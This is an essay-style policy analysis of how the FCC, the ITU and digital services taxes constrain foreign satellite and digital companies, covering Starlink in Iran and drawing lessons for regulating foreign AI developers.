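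Because the limits apply to each satellite separately, a large fleet can satisfy them and still leave a lot of debris. If each of an operator's 1,000 satellites has a 90 per cent chance of successful disposal, 100 disposals will fail on average. NASA suggested that the FCC set extra criteria for large constellations, which are groups of satellites that work together. The FCC declined for the time being, partly because neither agency had settled how many satellites make a constellation "large". This reason is slightly odd, since the FCC's fee schedule has set the threshold at 1,000 since 2025.

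### Relying on the regulator at home

Under Part 25, the FCC's older rulebook, a foreign operator could satisfy the debris requirement either by describing its debris plan in full, as an American applicant would, or by showing that its home regulator exercised "direct and effective" oversight of the plan. The second route is a form of equivalence, but the FCC decided on it for each applicant and never approved a whole country's rules.

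SpaceX asked the FCC in 2020 to reconsider the home-oversight route, calling it a "loophole" that let operators choose a home state with lenient rules and little opportunity for other satellite companies to comment. If the FCC would not abolish the route, SpaceX wanted each applicant to submit all the debris information it had filed with its home regulator, along with every authorisation that set conditions on debris. Its rivals OneWeb, Viasat and Kepler, which had all sought market access with foreign-licensed satellites, denied that there was a loophole and said the FCC had examined their systems as closely as American ones.

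The FCC sided with the rivals in *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2024). It said it knew of no foreign system that it had approved to a lower standard because the operator's home country also regulated it. SpaceX had cited Kepler, a Canadian operator, as an example of this, but FCC staff had reviewed Kepler's full debris plan and sent it several rounds of questions before deciding. The FCC added that, except in a few cases, applicants had preferred to describe their plans in full.

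The FCC was judging its own work, and SpaceX had a commercial interest in making entry harder for competitors. But the failure of SpaceX's example supports the FCC's judgment. That judgment is also more credible because applications are mostly public, so rivals have the means and the motive to find a weak one.

Few operators applied through the home-oversight route, which shows that the loophole, if there was one, let few satellites through, but also that the route saved operators very little work. An applicant had to document its home country's rules and answer questions while FCC staff compared the two systems. It was usually easier to describe the satellite itself. The FCC expected the work to shrink as its staff got to know a particular foreign regulator, because they could then skip questions that the regulator was known to ask. Equivalence seems to need either two regulators with long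 experience of each other's work or a formal decision that covers many suppliers at once.

### The 2026 rulebook

On 22 July 2026, the FCC voted unanimously to replace Part 25 with a new rulebook, Part 100. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) presents it as a licensing "assembly line" that replaces vague standards with bright-line rules. If an application complies with the rules, the FCC presumes that approving it is in the public interest.

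Foreign operators don't get the full benefit of this presumption. Requests for market access are on a list of categories that may need "targeted review", along with requests for waivers and for spectrum that the government also uses. The FCC says it must consider whether the applicant's home country has opened its market to American companies. There should be little to review for ordinary services from a WTO member, because the competitive-opportunities test still applies only to non-members and to services outside the WTO commitments. The FCC also says it will not process an application differently because it is on the list. The practical disadvantage may therefore be small, though a foreign operator has less certainty than an American one.

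Foreign operators must now also apply for the satellite itself. Under the old rules, they could enter the market through licences for individual ground stations, so the FCC might review several applications about one satellite. The FCC will set a grace period for operators that entered this way. Several companies asked for an exemption if they used American ground stations only to control their satellites or download data. The FCC refused, except for temporary permits for events such as launches and tests. A company with no American customers may therefore need market access just to use a ground station in the United States. A state with many data centres could similarly attach conditions to their use, even for AI developers that sell nothing there.

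Foreign applicants must supply the same information as American ones, including a debris plan. The market access section of Part 100 does not list the option of relying on home-country oversight, although the FCC describes its overall changes to market access as limited.

The FCC no longer has to approve a debris plan before it admits a satellite. Applicants certify that they meet the limits, file a supporting plan, and attest under penalty of perjury that their information is accurate. Other companies can look for errors while the application is open to comment, and the FCC can punish false statements later. Verizon warned that relying on certification could let more errors through. The FCC answered that false certifications would put an operator's authorisation at risk, and that it still collects most of the technical data that would expose them.

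An operator that hasn't finished designing its satellites can follow a stricter process. It certifies that the finished system will meet every debris limit, receives a conditional grant, and files its debris plan at least six months before the satellites are fitted to a rocket. It may not begin operations until the FCC has expressly approved the plan. NASA worried that problems found so late would be difficult to fix. The FCC thought six months was enough, and that the operator bore the risk of building satellites it couldn't use.

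Another condition concerns operators that reserve spectrum and then never launch. Under the new system, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), operators of constellations can choose to join a yearly "processing round" that gives them a defined priority in sharing spectrum. Those that join, including foreign operators, must post a bond, which the FCC set at $10 million. The bond falls as the operator launches satellites and reaches zero when 90 per cent of the system is in place. A company that launches on schedule pays only the cost of obtaining the bond, whereas one that never intended to launch could lose a large sum.

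The FCC also considered whether American companies should be able to license their satellites abroad and then serve the United States as foreign operators. TechFreedom, an American think tank, wanted to bar any company incorporated in the United States from doing this. The FCC declined because companies could escape such a rule by rearranging their corporate structures. It did require operators to hold a full FCC licence if they want the United States to enter their satellites in the United Nations register of space objects. SpaceX's concern about lenient home states therefore remains, but a company gains little from licensing in one if it must still meet American debris limits to reach American customers.

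### A fee for access

The FCC also charges for access. In 1993 Congress told it to recover the cost of its work through yearly regulatory fees. Until 2020 it collected them only from satellites it had licensed itself, so American licensees carried the whole cost while foreign competitors with access to the same customers paid nothing. It then extended the fees to those competitors, arguing that their applications took as much work as American ones and that they gained as much from its protection against radio interference and debris.

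Telesat and other foreign operators challenged the decision in court. Their best evidence was a 1993 congressional report, according to which the fees would "apply only to space stations directly licensed by the Commission". They also argued that Congress had accepted this reading by leaving it in place for 25 years, and that benefiting from the FCC's work could not be enough to require payment, because television networks and internet providers benefited without paying these fees.

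The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in June 2021. The judges found nothing in the text of the law that corresponded to the sentence in the report. They also thought the sentence's drafters had probably meant the intergovernmental satellite organisations of the time, since foreign commercial satellites with general access to the American market didn't yet exist. When Congress amended the law in 2018, it told the FCC to consider the benefits that payers receive, and it exempted noncommercial radio and television stations but not foreign satellites. According to FindLaw, the court concluded that the test for charging fees should be benefits rather than licences.

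The FCC's *FY 2026 Regulatory Fees* (2026) lists the current rates, which are the same for American and foreign-licensed systems:

- $183,590 a year for each satellite in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator;
- $441,435 for a constellation in other orbits with fewer than 1,000 authorised satellites;
- $3,384,345 for a constellation with 1,000 or more.

Operators licensed under a simplified process for small satellites pay a fee of $14,520. Part 100 abolishes that process, and the FCC deferred the question of fees. If these operators moved into the ordinary category for constellations, their fee would rise thirtyfold.

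The FCC's charge is a virtual tax that also raises money, but it is not a bilateral levy, because it applies to every operator regardless of home country. It removed an advantage that foreign satellite operators had before 2020, when only domestic operators paid. A host state that funds its AI regulator only from fees on its own developers would give foreign developers the same advantage.

Congress intended the fee to pay for a regulator, so it is badly designed as a tax on debris. It depends, in two broad steps, on how many satellites the FCC has authorised and not on how much debris they leave, so the cost per satellite varies oddly.

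| Authorised satellites | Yearly fee | Fee per satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $441,435 | $44,144 |
| 999 | $441,435 | $442 |
| 1,000 | $3,384,345 | $3,384 |
| 7,500 | $3,384,345 | $451 |

The FCC's fee rises by $2.9 million a year when an operator goes from 999 satellites to 1,000, but no other addition changes it. The fee can therefore reduce the number of satellites only by keeping an operator below 1,000 or driving it out of the market. Rao, Burgess and Kaffine's ideal fee, by contrast, applies to every satellite.

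A fixed fee is most likely to drive out small operators, which aren't necessarily the ones that cause the most risk. The fee does not depend on how much business they do in the United States, so an operator whose constellation makes a profit of $400,000 a year from American customers would do better to give them up than to pay $441,435. If the constellation made $400 million, the fee would be about 0.1 per cent of its profit.

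### Europe's draft law and the dispute over reciprocity

The American system depends on other countries letting American satellites in, and the European Union's plans have made that access uncertain. The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would require operators from outside the EU to register before selling satellite services or data there, and to meet European rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental impact. The Commission could also declare another country's rules equivalent, so that operators from that country could comply by following their home rules.

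Such a decision would extend to a whole country what the FCC's home-oversight route gave one applicant at a time. It would save a lot of paperwork, because the country's operators would no longer each have to prove that their regulator was competent. But it would also give the Commission bargaining power. A country with good enough debris rules, and all its operators, might still wait years for recognition because of an unrelated dispute.

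The proposal also puts heavier duties on larger constellations, with a top category for those of at least 1,000 satellites. Starlink is far above that threshold, while OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat, is below it with roughly 650. Americans can therefore argue that the rule is aimed at an American company despite its neutral wording. Europeans can answer that a network of 11,000 satellites creates risks that a network of 650 does not, and that the FCC uses the same threshold to set its fees. Both arguments have some force. Under WTO rules, the important question would be whether the duties match the risk or go further than they need to.

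In March 2026 the FCC asked companies where foreign rules were keeping American satellites out, and it quoted several of the replies in its July order. AnySignal, a radio company, complained that an American operator that wants a ground station in Canada needs several approvals in sequence, each with a long wait. AST SpaceMobile, which connects ordinary phones to satellites, feared that another European proposal, the Digital Networks Act, would limit foreign ownership and favour applicants that buy their satellites from European suppliers, which might break the EU's WTO commitments. SpaceX said that the companies defending such policies abroad were the same ones that wanted to restrict their American competitors.

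The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, asked the FCC to look closely at the "discriminatory effects" of the EU Space Act. It still recommended keeping the American market open, but argued that openness is worth less to the United States if other countries don't reciprocate. This is only partly true, because the FCC opened the market in 1997 mainly so that competition would give American customers lower prices and more choice, and they get those benefits however Europe treats Starlink. Closing the market would hurt them, much as country 2's tax hurt its own customers in Jain and Rao's model. A threat to close it might still persuade the EU to soften its rules, and the American market's value makes the threat more credible.

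Eutelsat, Luxembourg's SES and the Satellite Industry Association, an American trade group, told the FCC that it was too early to change the rules while foreign markets were changing so much. The FCC agreed for the moment. SpaceQ's *FCC overhauls orbital licensing with new Part 100 framework* (2026) reported that Canadian operators would face "new reciprocity checks", but the July order kept the existing test and put off any wider decision on reciprocity. If the FCC later extended the competitive-opportunities test to WTO members, the change would be hard to reconcile with the promises the United States made in 1997.

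A host state that puts conditions on foreign AI developers should expect a similar reaction. The developers' home state will ask whether the rules burden its companies more than others, and it may threaten the host state's companies in return.

### What an AI regulator could copy

The application file is the simplest part of the satellite process to copy for AI. A foreign developer would submit its safety evaluations, a description of its safeguards and a local contact, and other companies and outside researchers could comment. Rivals are useful critics, as SpaceX's complaints show. Some test results would have to stay secret because they could help an attacker.

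The FCC's timetable would be too slow for AI, however. The agency has 30 days to check that an application is complete, and comments usually take another 15. If it hasn't decided after a further 60 days, it must explain why. That makes 105 days with no guarantee of an answer. A satellite may work for years, so its operator can perhaps wait that long, but an AI developer may release a better model within months. Users who can't get the new model will be tempted to reach it through a server abroad.

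An AI regulator could divide its work along the lines of Part 100. For most models, the developer could file its results, certify that they are true and start serving customers before the regulator checked the file. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator could require approval before release, as the FCC does when an operator puts off its debris plan. Certificates deter lying only if the signer is within reach of the courts. The American contact who can switch off a ground station is a good precedent, provided the AI developer's contact has real authority over the service.

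The regulator would also need a substitute for NASA's software. That software should give the same collision risk whenever engineers enter the same satellite design, but teams testing the same chatbot can get very different results because they ask it different questions. A host state could publish a standard procedure and keep some of the questions secret. Suppose it required that attempts to get usable instructions for a nerve agent from a model succeed less than once in 10,000 tries. If the developer made 30,000 independent attempts and all failed, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the model met the limit. That confidence would apply only to the kinds of question the developer had asked, and an attacker will look for others.

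Relying on a home regulator makes sense only if the home state has binding rules and enforces them. The FCC's experience suggests that asking each developer to prove that its home state does so would save little work. SpaceX's rejected proposal may suit AI better. A small country could ask a developer for copies of everything it has filed with its home regulator and of any conditions the regulator has set. Sending copies takes almost no effort, so the developer would have little reason to leave. The country would not learn about dangers the home regulator had missed, but it would know far more than it could find out by itself.

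Duties that continue after entry matter more for AI than for satellites, because a developer can change a model every week, while an operator can't redesign a satellite in orbit. The FCC requires operators to keep their debris plans up to date. An American-licensed operator that adds another company's radio equipment to its satellite need only give 30 days' notice if the debris plan and operating limits stay the same. Otherwise, it must apply for a modification. An AI regulator could likewise accept a notice when a developer redesigns its app, but require new tests when the developer trains a new model or lets an existing one run code on users' computers.

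It would be a mistake for an AI regulator to copy Part 100's limit on questions. FCC staff may ask an applicant only about matters that an existing rule covers, which protects operators from endless questioning. This is reasonable for debris, because engineers have understood its main dangers for decades. But AI developers sometimes discover abilities in their models that nobody had thought to regulate, and a regulator that couldn't ask about them would learn of them from incident reports, after harm had occurred.

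Fees could pay for all this if they rose with the size of the business. Suppose an AI office needs $12 million a year and 66 developers serve the country. Equal fees would be about $182,000 each, enough to drive out a developer that makes $100,000 there. The office could instead raise the same amount by charging the six largest developers $1.5 million each and the other 60 $50,000 each. Intermediate rates would avoid a jump like the one in the FCC's fees at 1,000 satellites. For free open-weight models, the office would have to charge the companies that re-host them.

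## Starlink in Iran: satellite service without permission

The FCC has leverage over foreign satellite operators because they want American customers and often need ground stations in the United States. Iran has neither advantage over SpaceX's Starlink. A Starlink customer needs only a terminal, a small portable dish that exchanges signals directly with the satellites. The satellites can pass the traffic to a ground station in another country, so SpaceX needs no office or equipment in Iran. Iran bans the service on security grounds, but people smuggle terminals in and use them on subscriptions registered to addresses abroad.

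The number of Starlink terminals in Iran is uncertain. *Review of the Islamic Republic of Iran's letter*, by ASL19, a group that works against internet censorship in Iran, reports hundreds in 2022 but gives no source. Iran says it lacks the equipment to find them all. SpaceX could probably count them, based on what emerged in the dispute.

### A complaint against two states

Iran took the matter to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. Its twelve-member Radio Regulations Board considers disputes under the Radio Regulations, the treaty that governs radio.

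SpaceX is not a party to the dispute because the treaty binds only states. A company that wants international recognition for its frequencies needs a government to file for them. Norway filed for the satellite systems behind Starlink and listed the United States as an associated state. The ITU's constitution requires governments to make the operators they authorise follow the rules, so Iran could only ask Norway and the United States to act.

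The rules favour Iran. Article 18 of the Radio Regulations forbids companies and private persons to run a transmitting station, such as a Starlink terminal, without a government licence. Resolution 22 deals specifically with satellite terminals. According to the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, a web page that collects the Board's decisions, the resolution requires a state that files for a satellite system to limit the system's terminals to those the local government has authorised, "to the extent practicable". If a country reports unauthorised terminals that it cannot stop by itself, the filing state must cooperate "to the maximum extent possible". Most of the argument has been about what those two phrases require.

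The Board first considered the complaint in March 2023 and asked Iran for details. Iran tested a terminal on its territory and showed that the terminal could reach an internet exchange abroad. Later that year, the Board concluded that the transmissions broke the rules and asked Norway and the United States to have the terminals disabled. It added that a ban in Starlink's terms of service was not enough. The Board has repeated the request at every meeting since, usually in stronger words.

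In November 2025 the Board concluded that an associated state, as the United States then was, has no obligations under the Radio Regulations. This left Norway, the filing state, solely responsible. By the next meeting, in March 2026, the United States had also become a filing state, because some of its own frequencies supporting Starlink had come into use. Since then, the Board has addressed its demands to both countries.

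### Can Starlink switch off terminals by country?

The Board asked whether SpaceX could disable service over a given territory. In the American reply of June 2024, printed in the trade publication Space Intel Report (2024), the FCC said that turning off a global constellation's beams over one area was "neither required nor practicable" because this could affect other countries. It also said that Iran was free to control its own borders and that the ITU had no role in that.

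SpaceX can refuse service to one dish while still serving all the others nearby. It doesn't need to switch off a satellite's beam, which could well cut off customers in a neighbouring country because the area a beam covers can cross a border. The Board made this point in early 2025, when it said that Iran's request concerned terminals, not removing a territory from the coverage area or policing a border.

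SpaceX has to know where dishes are to refuse them by location. The best evidence that it does came from its own system, which sent a warning message in English and Persian to users who connected from Iran. The Board concluded in March 2024 that Starlink seemed to check locations systematically. Satellite operators later described at ITU technical meetings how they disable unauthorised terminals. In November 2025 the Board noted that Starlink had recently found and disabled more than 2,500 terminals operating illegally in another area.

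Norway and the United States also argued that no operator could verify the location of every terminal in the world. The Board agreed that this wasn't required, but held that the duty to act begins when a country reports unauthorised transmissions, whether or not that country can identify each dish. This mattered because SpaceX had disabled only the terminals that Iran identified. Iran said the others were hard to find because the dishes are small and its terrain is vast and difficult. The Board also complained several times that Iran had never described what it did to look for them.

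The home states' legal argument is stronger than their technical one. Resolution 22 doesn't say that an operator must locate terminals and switch them off, and in 2025 the Board called this an "implied" requirement. The United States argues that governments drafted the text narrowly on purpose. It also argues that related rules would not be on the agenda of the next World Radiocommunication Conference, where governments revise the Radio Regulations, if governments had already agreed on them. Still, a state is hardly cooperating "to the maximum extent possible" if it declines to ask its operator to switch off the terminals, when the operator can do so and has done so elsewhere.

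### Where Starlink did restrict service

South Africa's regulator announced in November 2023 that Starlink was unlicensed there and illegal to use. People had been using terminals registered in other countries through the service's roaming feature, much as Iranians do. According to Space Intel Report, SpaceX told users in South Africa that it would switch off the service. The journalist de Selding (2026) reported that Uganda got illegal terminals switched off in just 24 hours, while more than two years of effort over Iran had failed.

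The difference is probably commercial, at least in part. South Africa had a licence to offer, although it required SpaceX to give historically disadvantaged groups 30 per cent of the local business. An operator that hopes for a licence has a reason not to defy the regulator that grants it. Iran told the Board in 2023 that SpaceX had never applied for one. Iran had already shut Starlink out of its market, the heaviest penalty a market-access condition can carry, so it had nothing further to threaten. Compliance would have ended whatever income SpaceX earned from the subscriptions registered abroad and brought nothing in return.

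American policy also favoured leaving the terminals on. After protests broke out in Iran in 2022, the US Treasury issued General License D-2, which exempts personal communications services from sanctions. ASL19 credits the licence with a key role in opening services such as Starlink to Iranians. Iran was therefore asking SpaceX to act against the declared policy of the company's home state, which had no strong reason to oppose what South Africa and Uganda were asking for.

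### A ruling without a penalty

In February 2026 Iran asked the ITU's Radio Regulations Board to begin suspending Starlink's frequency filings. The *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record the discussion that followed in March. The United States maintained that the Board had exceeded its mandate and taken over governments' right to make the rules. The Board rejected this and found Norway in breach, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend the filings. One member, Fianko, said the Board had used all the tools it had and had no mandate to enforce anything.

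The Radio Regulations let the Board cancel filings for satellites that are not in use, but give it no similar power over satellites used where they shouldn't be. In November 2025 it had the entries for two Mexican satellite networks cancelled, as the ITU's *Summary of Decisions of the 100th Meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2025) records. ITU staff had asked Mexico to show that the networks were still operating and sent two reminders, but received no reply. When Norway didn't reply in March 2026, it lost nothing.

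Starlink could have kept transmitting even if its entry in the ITU's register had been suspended. An entry gives a system a claim to protection from radio interference, so losing it might have hurt SpaceX in disputes with rival operators. Suspension would therefore have been a more serious threat than another letter.

The next meeting, which ended on 3 July 2026, changed little. According to the ITU's *Summary of Decisions of 102nd Meeting of the RRB* (2026), Iran asked again for suspension, neither home state replied, and the Board repeated its demands and again acknowledged its lack of power. The Board will report the problem to the radio conference, which de Selding (2026) lists as opening on 18 October 2027. Some governments have already proposed amending Resolution 22 to spell out what filing states must do. A clearer text would weaken the American legal argument, but enforcement would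 still depend on Norway and the United States.

The main obstacle is whether the parties are willing to act against unauthorised terminals. An ITU official explained in March that such terminals seldom reach the Board because they usually turn up in countries where the operator also sells a licensed service. The operator stands to lose money and reputation, and the regulators want to keep their commitments, so everybody has an interest in stopping the transmissions. In Iran's case, nobody on the other side had that interest. By then the United States was at war with Iran, having launched strikes with Israel on 28 February (Paoletto, 2026, *Iran Used Elon Musk's Starlink to Attack US Forces*).

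Iran has instead tried to pressure Norway. In October 2026 it summoned the Norwegian ambassador and demanded "effective and immediate" action, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026).

Otherwise Iran can act only within its own territory. It can confiscate terminals, which it claims the right to keep (Reuters, *Iran calls seized Starlink gear 'lawful spoils'*, 2026). It can also jam the signal, and an Iranian official says the country disrupted Starlink during the events of January 2026 (APA, *Iran says Starlink would be a legitimate target*, 2026). The ITU official noted that jamming reception within a country's own territory is not, strictly speaking, illegal under international law. These measures hurt the people who use the terminals but cost SpaceX almost nothing, because it has no licensed business in Iran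 to fine.

Leaving the terminals on may have helped Iran attack American forces. The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that Iran had used Starlink in such attacks, and that SpaceX staff had linked two unauthorised uses to Iran's efforts (Reuters, *Iran used Starlink in attacks on US forces, Washington Post reports*, 2026). SpaceX calls the story "patently false" and says it has no evidence of such use, either its own or from the Pentagon. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *SpaceX demands Washington Post retraction over Iran Starlink report*, the Post stood by its report, President Trump called it possible and the Pentagon disputed only one detail. If the Post is right, the American government had its own military reason to want tighter control over terminals in Iran.

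### The censorship objection

Many people will be glad that Iran failed to stop the service. The Iranian government routes internet traffic through gateways where it can block and monitor what people read and write. ASL19 counts 17 past shutdowns. During the protests of January 2026, the government cut off the internet nationwide, and for the first 48 hours effectively only media affiliated with it remained active. Iran told the ITU that terrorists were using Starlink to coordinate sabotage. ASL19 found no independent evidence of this and says that the main users are ordinary citizens, activists and journalists. If the Board's decisions had stopped the service, many of them would have lost their only connection to the outside world during the shutdown.

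ASL19 goes further and claims that the Board agreed with Norway that Iran must first identify specific terminals, but the Board's published decisions show the opposite. The objection doesn't depend on Norway being right about the law, though, because enforcing a clear rule can still do harm.

The Board is poorly placed to weigh that harm, because Article 18 applies whenever a government has not licensed a transmitter, whatever its reasons for refusing. South Africa's ownership policy and Iran's censorship therefore get the same formal protection. In practice, SpaceX and its home states decided which government to obey. Iranians who rely on Starlink benefited from that choice, but the next one may be harder to defend. A small democracy with a sound safety rule and few paying customers could be ignored in the same way.

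Conditions on AI developers raise the same difficulty. A government that can bar a chatbot for lack of safety evaluations can also bar it for answering questions about a protest, and a home state that helps to enforce every foreign condition will end up enforcing censorship. A host state can make its conditions easier for home states to support by requiring only test results and incident reports, without restricting what the model may say about politics. Home states would then have a principled basis for helping to enforce some conditions and not others, although they could still refuse for selfish reasons.

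### Dishes and downloads

Starlink terminals kept working in Iran despite a ruling in the country's favour from an international body. In one respect the service should have been easy to control, because it depends on hardware. Somebody has to buy a dish, carry it across the border and put it where it has a view of the sky, so customs officers or police can find it. A single company also runs the network and can tell where the dishes are.

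Unlike Starlink, an AI service needs no special equipment, and police who find a phone can't infer that its owner uses an AI service. A Starlink dish must also transmit to satellites, which makes its position hard to hide, while a chatbot user can get around a geofence. An AI developer that wanted to help a host state would therefore find it harder than SpaceX to identify which users to refuse, though payment details would reveal some of them. A country that blocks AI services through its internet providers can't block them this way for people with a satellite terminal, because their traffic bypasses those providers.

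Open-weight models are even harder to keep out than Starlink terminals. A smuggled dish connects perhaps a household or an office, but a model smuggled in on a memory card can be copied and run on any suitable computer. SpaceX could switch off the terminals in Iran if it chose to, or if Norway and the United States made it, but no developer or home state could disable models that people have already downloaded.

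## Taxes on foreign digital companies

Iran had almost no SpaceX income to threaten. Britain and France have more leverage over Google, Amazon and Meta, which earn billions from people there, and both countries tax that revenue. A digital services tax is a percentage of a company's revenue from certain online services used in a country, whether or not the company has an office there. These taxes are therefore good evidence of whether a host state can impose a cost on foreign digital suppliers and keep it in place.

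### How the tax works

Under an international tax system that dates from 1928, a country can generally tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a physical presence there, such as a branch or a factory. A search engine can make large profits in a country without one. In 2021 governments agreed on the outline of a replacement, Pillar One, which would let countries with many users tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits and would end digital services taxes. *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026), describes that effort as stalled. In the meantime, several countries tax digital companies' revenue instead of their profits.

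The tax depends on where users are, not where payment is made. If a business in country A buys advertisements from a platform in country B and people in country C see them, country C taxes the platform's revenue, even though nobody in C paid for anything. The platform works out C's share from internet addresses, location data or user profiles. A geofence relies on much the same information, but errors matter less for a tax. If 2 per cent of users hide their location, the tax bill changes by about 2 per cent, whereas a geofence fails completely for those users.

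Most of these taxes apply only to groups whose worldwide and local revenues both exceed set thresholds. They usually apply regardless of nationality, but most groups of that size are American. For the 2020–21 tax year, 18 groups paid the British tax, and five of them paid about 90 per cent of it. Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026) reports 32 payers in 2025–26.

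A tax on revenue takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. A 3 per cent tax takes 6 per cent of the profit of a company with a 50 per cent margin, and 60 per cent of the profit of a company with a 5 per cent margin. Companies that make a loss usually owe the tax too, which would matter to AI developers that spend more than they earn. Britain makes an exception by offering a calculation that lowers the tax for services with margins below 2.5 per cent.

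### Four countries

France, the United Kingdom, India and Canada all adopted such a tax, and two have since dropped it. The rates and thresholds below come from Hebous and colleagues.

| Country | Rate | Worldwide threshold | Local threshold | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | €750 million | €25 million | In force |
| United Kingdom | 2% | £500 million | £25 million | In force |
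| India (2020 levy) | 2% | None | About €220,000 | Abolished August 2024 |
| Canada | 3% | €750 million | C$20 million | Withdrawn June 2025 |

France passed its tax in July 2019, suspended it during international talks, and resumed collection in December 2020. The tax covers online advertising and intermediation services, such as marketplaces that connect buyers and sellers. A group whose French revenue grows from €24.9 million to €25.1 million goes from paying nothing to paying about €750,000, a jump similar to the one in the FCC's satellite fees. The amount France collects from the tax is uncertain. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, puts it at $866 million in 2024 and calls Britain's £944 million "nearly 10% more" (CCIA 2026). That comparison works only if both amounts are in the same currency, so either the dollar sign or the comparison is wrong.

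The British figures are much better. According to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), the tax on search engines, social media and online marketplaces raised £380 million in 2021–22, against a forecast of £275 million, and £808 million in 2024–25. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026), citing official data, gives the following year's total as £944 million. Setting up the tax cost HMRC, the revenue authority, only £6.3 million. Britain also avoids the French jump by exempting the first £25 million of local revenue, so a group that earns £1 billion from British users pays 2 per cent of £975 million, or £19.5 million.

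India had two levies. The first, introduced in 2016, applied to online advertising, and the Indian customer withheld it from its payment to the foreign platform. The second, introduced in 2020, applied only to foreign suppliers and covered almost all digital services. It also taxed the full value of a marketplace sale, not just the commission. On a €100 sale with a €15 commission, the British tax would be €0.30 and the Indian levy €2. India abolished the 2020 levy in August 2024 and the 2016 levy in April 2025.

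Canada's digital services tax became law in June 2024 but applied to revenue earned since January 2022, so the first payment, due on 30 June 2025, would have covered three years. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax, and on 29 June the Canadian government announced that it would drop the tax. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

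These sums are large for a regulator but small for a state. Most countries with a digital services tax raise less than 0.1 per cent of their total tax revenue from it.

### Who bore the cost

Amazon told its French sellers in August 2019 that it would raise their fees by 3 per cent because of France's digital tax, according to Tax Notes' *Amazon Hikes Seller Fees in Wake of French Digital Tax* (2019). It announced a 2 per cent increase in Britain the following year, as the Tax Foundation's *Who Will Ultimately Pay the UK Digital Services Tax* describes, and later added 3 per cent in Canada. A Canadian seller told Reevely (2025) that the monthly charge would have paid for another employee. Google adds 2 per cent to advertisers' bills for Britain and France, 2.5 per cent for Italy, 3 per cent for Spain and 5 per cent for Austria.

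A surcharge does not prove that customers bear the cost of the tax. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, so an advertiser can offset a 2 per cent surcharge by lowering its bid by 2 per cent. If all advertisers do this, Google bears the tax.

Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026), in *Navigating the Amazon*, found that in most countries Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax, and that sellers passed most of the increase on to shoppers. They collected the fees Amazon charged for storing, packing and delivering other companies' goods in France, Italy, Spain, Britain and Germany between December 2017 and February 2022. Germany had no such tax, so it served as a comparison throughout. They also compared the prices of identical products on Amazon's sites. Outside sellers who use Amazon's delivery service pay fees that are subject to the tax, while Amazon's own retail sales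 are not. If the outside sellers' prices rise faster than Amazon's once the tax begins, the tax is the likely cause.

An earlier version of the study, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025), reports that those prices rose by 0.8 to 2.6 per cent, depending on the country. As a check, it also looks at new books in France and Spain, where the law fixes their prices and sellers could not easily pass on a higher fee. Book prices there showed no effect, while other prices rose.

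The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2025 version put the average fee increase at only half the tax, and its estimates depended heavily on the statistical method. For Britain, it found that fees rose 6.8 per cent after a 2 per cent tax. Some of that increase presumably reflects other costs, since Britain was leaving the EU's single market at the time. The study also lacked data over time on referral fees, the commission Amazon takes on each sale, and those were the fees Amazon said it would raise in France.

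Hebous and colleagues compared imports of digital services with imports of other services, in countries that adopted a tax on digital companies and countries that didn't. They found that digital imports fell relative to other service imports after adoption. This is consistent with customers facing higher prices, though the researchers accept that it doesn't establish who paid the tax. They also cite a forecast, made before the French tax took effect, that consumers would bear about 55 per cent of the cost, businesses that use the platforms 40 per cent, and the large internet companies 5 per cent.

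EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* plausibly suggests that companies might instead bear the tax themselves, because serving one more user costs them so little. A search engine that pays 2 per cent of its revenue in tax still does best by maximising that revenue, so its best price doesn't change. A company with substantial costs per customer has a reason to raise its prices. If a parcel costs Amazon £5 to handle, it needs a fee of £5 to break even without the tax and about £5.10 with it.

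AI developers are closer to Amazon than to a search engine in this respect, because every answer uses computing power. A host state that taxes chatbots should therefore expect users in that state to pay a good part of the tax. Competition could reduce their share, since a developer that raises its prices may lose customers to an untaxed rival.

The British government accepts that some companies have passed the tax on. It sees no sign of wider damage, because the online advertising market has kept growing, but it concedes that this growth is not conclusive evidence. The market might have grown faster without the tax.

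### American retaliation

The United States has opposed these taxes from the start, mainly under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs. In July 2020 the USTR announced 25 per cent tariffs on a range of French goods, but repeatedly delayed them. By that July it had also opened investigations into ten other trading partners. In January 2021 it found that the taxes of Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom discriminated against American companies (USTR, 2021).

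In October 2021 the United States reached a truce with five European countries. It dropped its tariffs, and they agreed to let American companies offset some of the tax they had paid against future bills under Pillar One. The European countries kept collecting their taxes in the meantime. India and Turkey reached similar agreements that November, according to a timeline by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The truce depended on Pillar One, which never took effect.

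The second Trump administration revived the dispute within weeks. A White House memorandum of February 2025, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*, empowered the Trade Representative to renew the old investigations and raised the possibility of a case against Canada. Canada gave way four months later. The Trade Representative then threatened to retaliate against European companies as well as European goods, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

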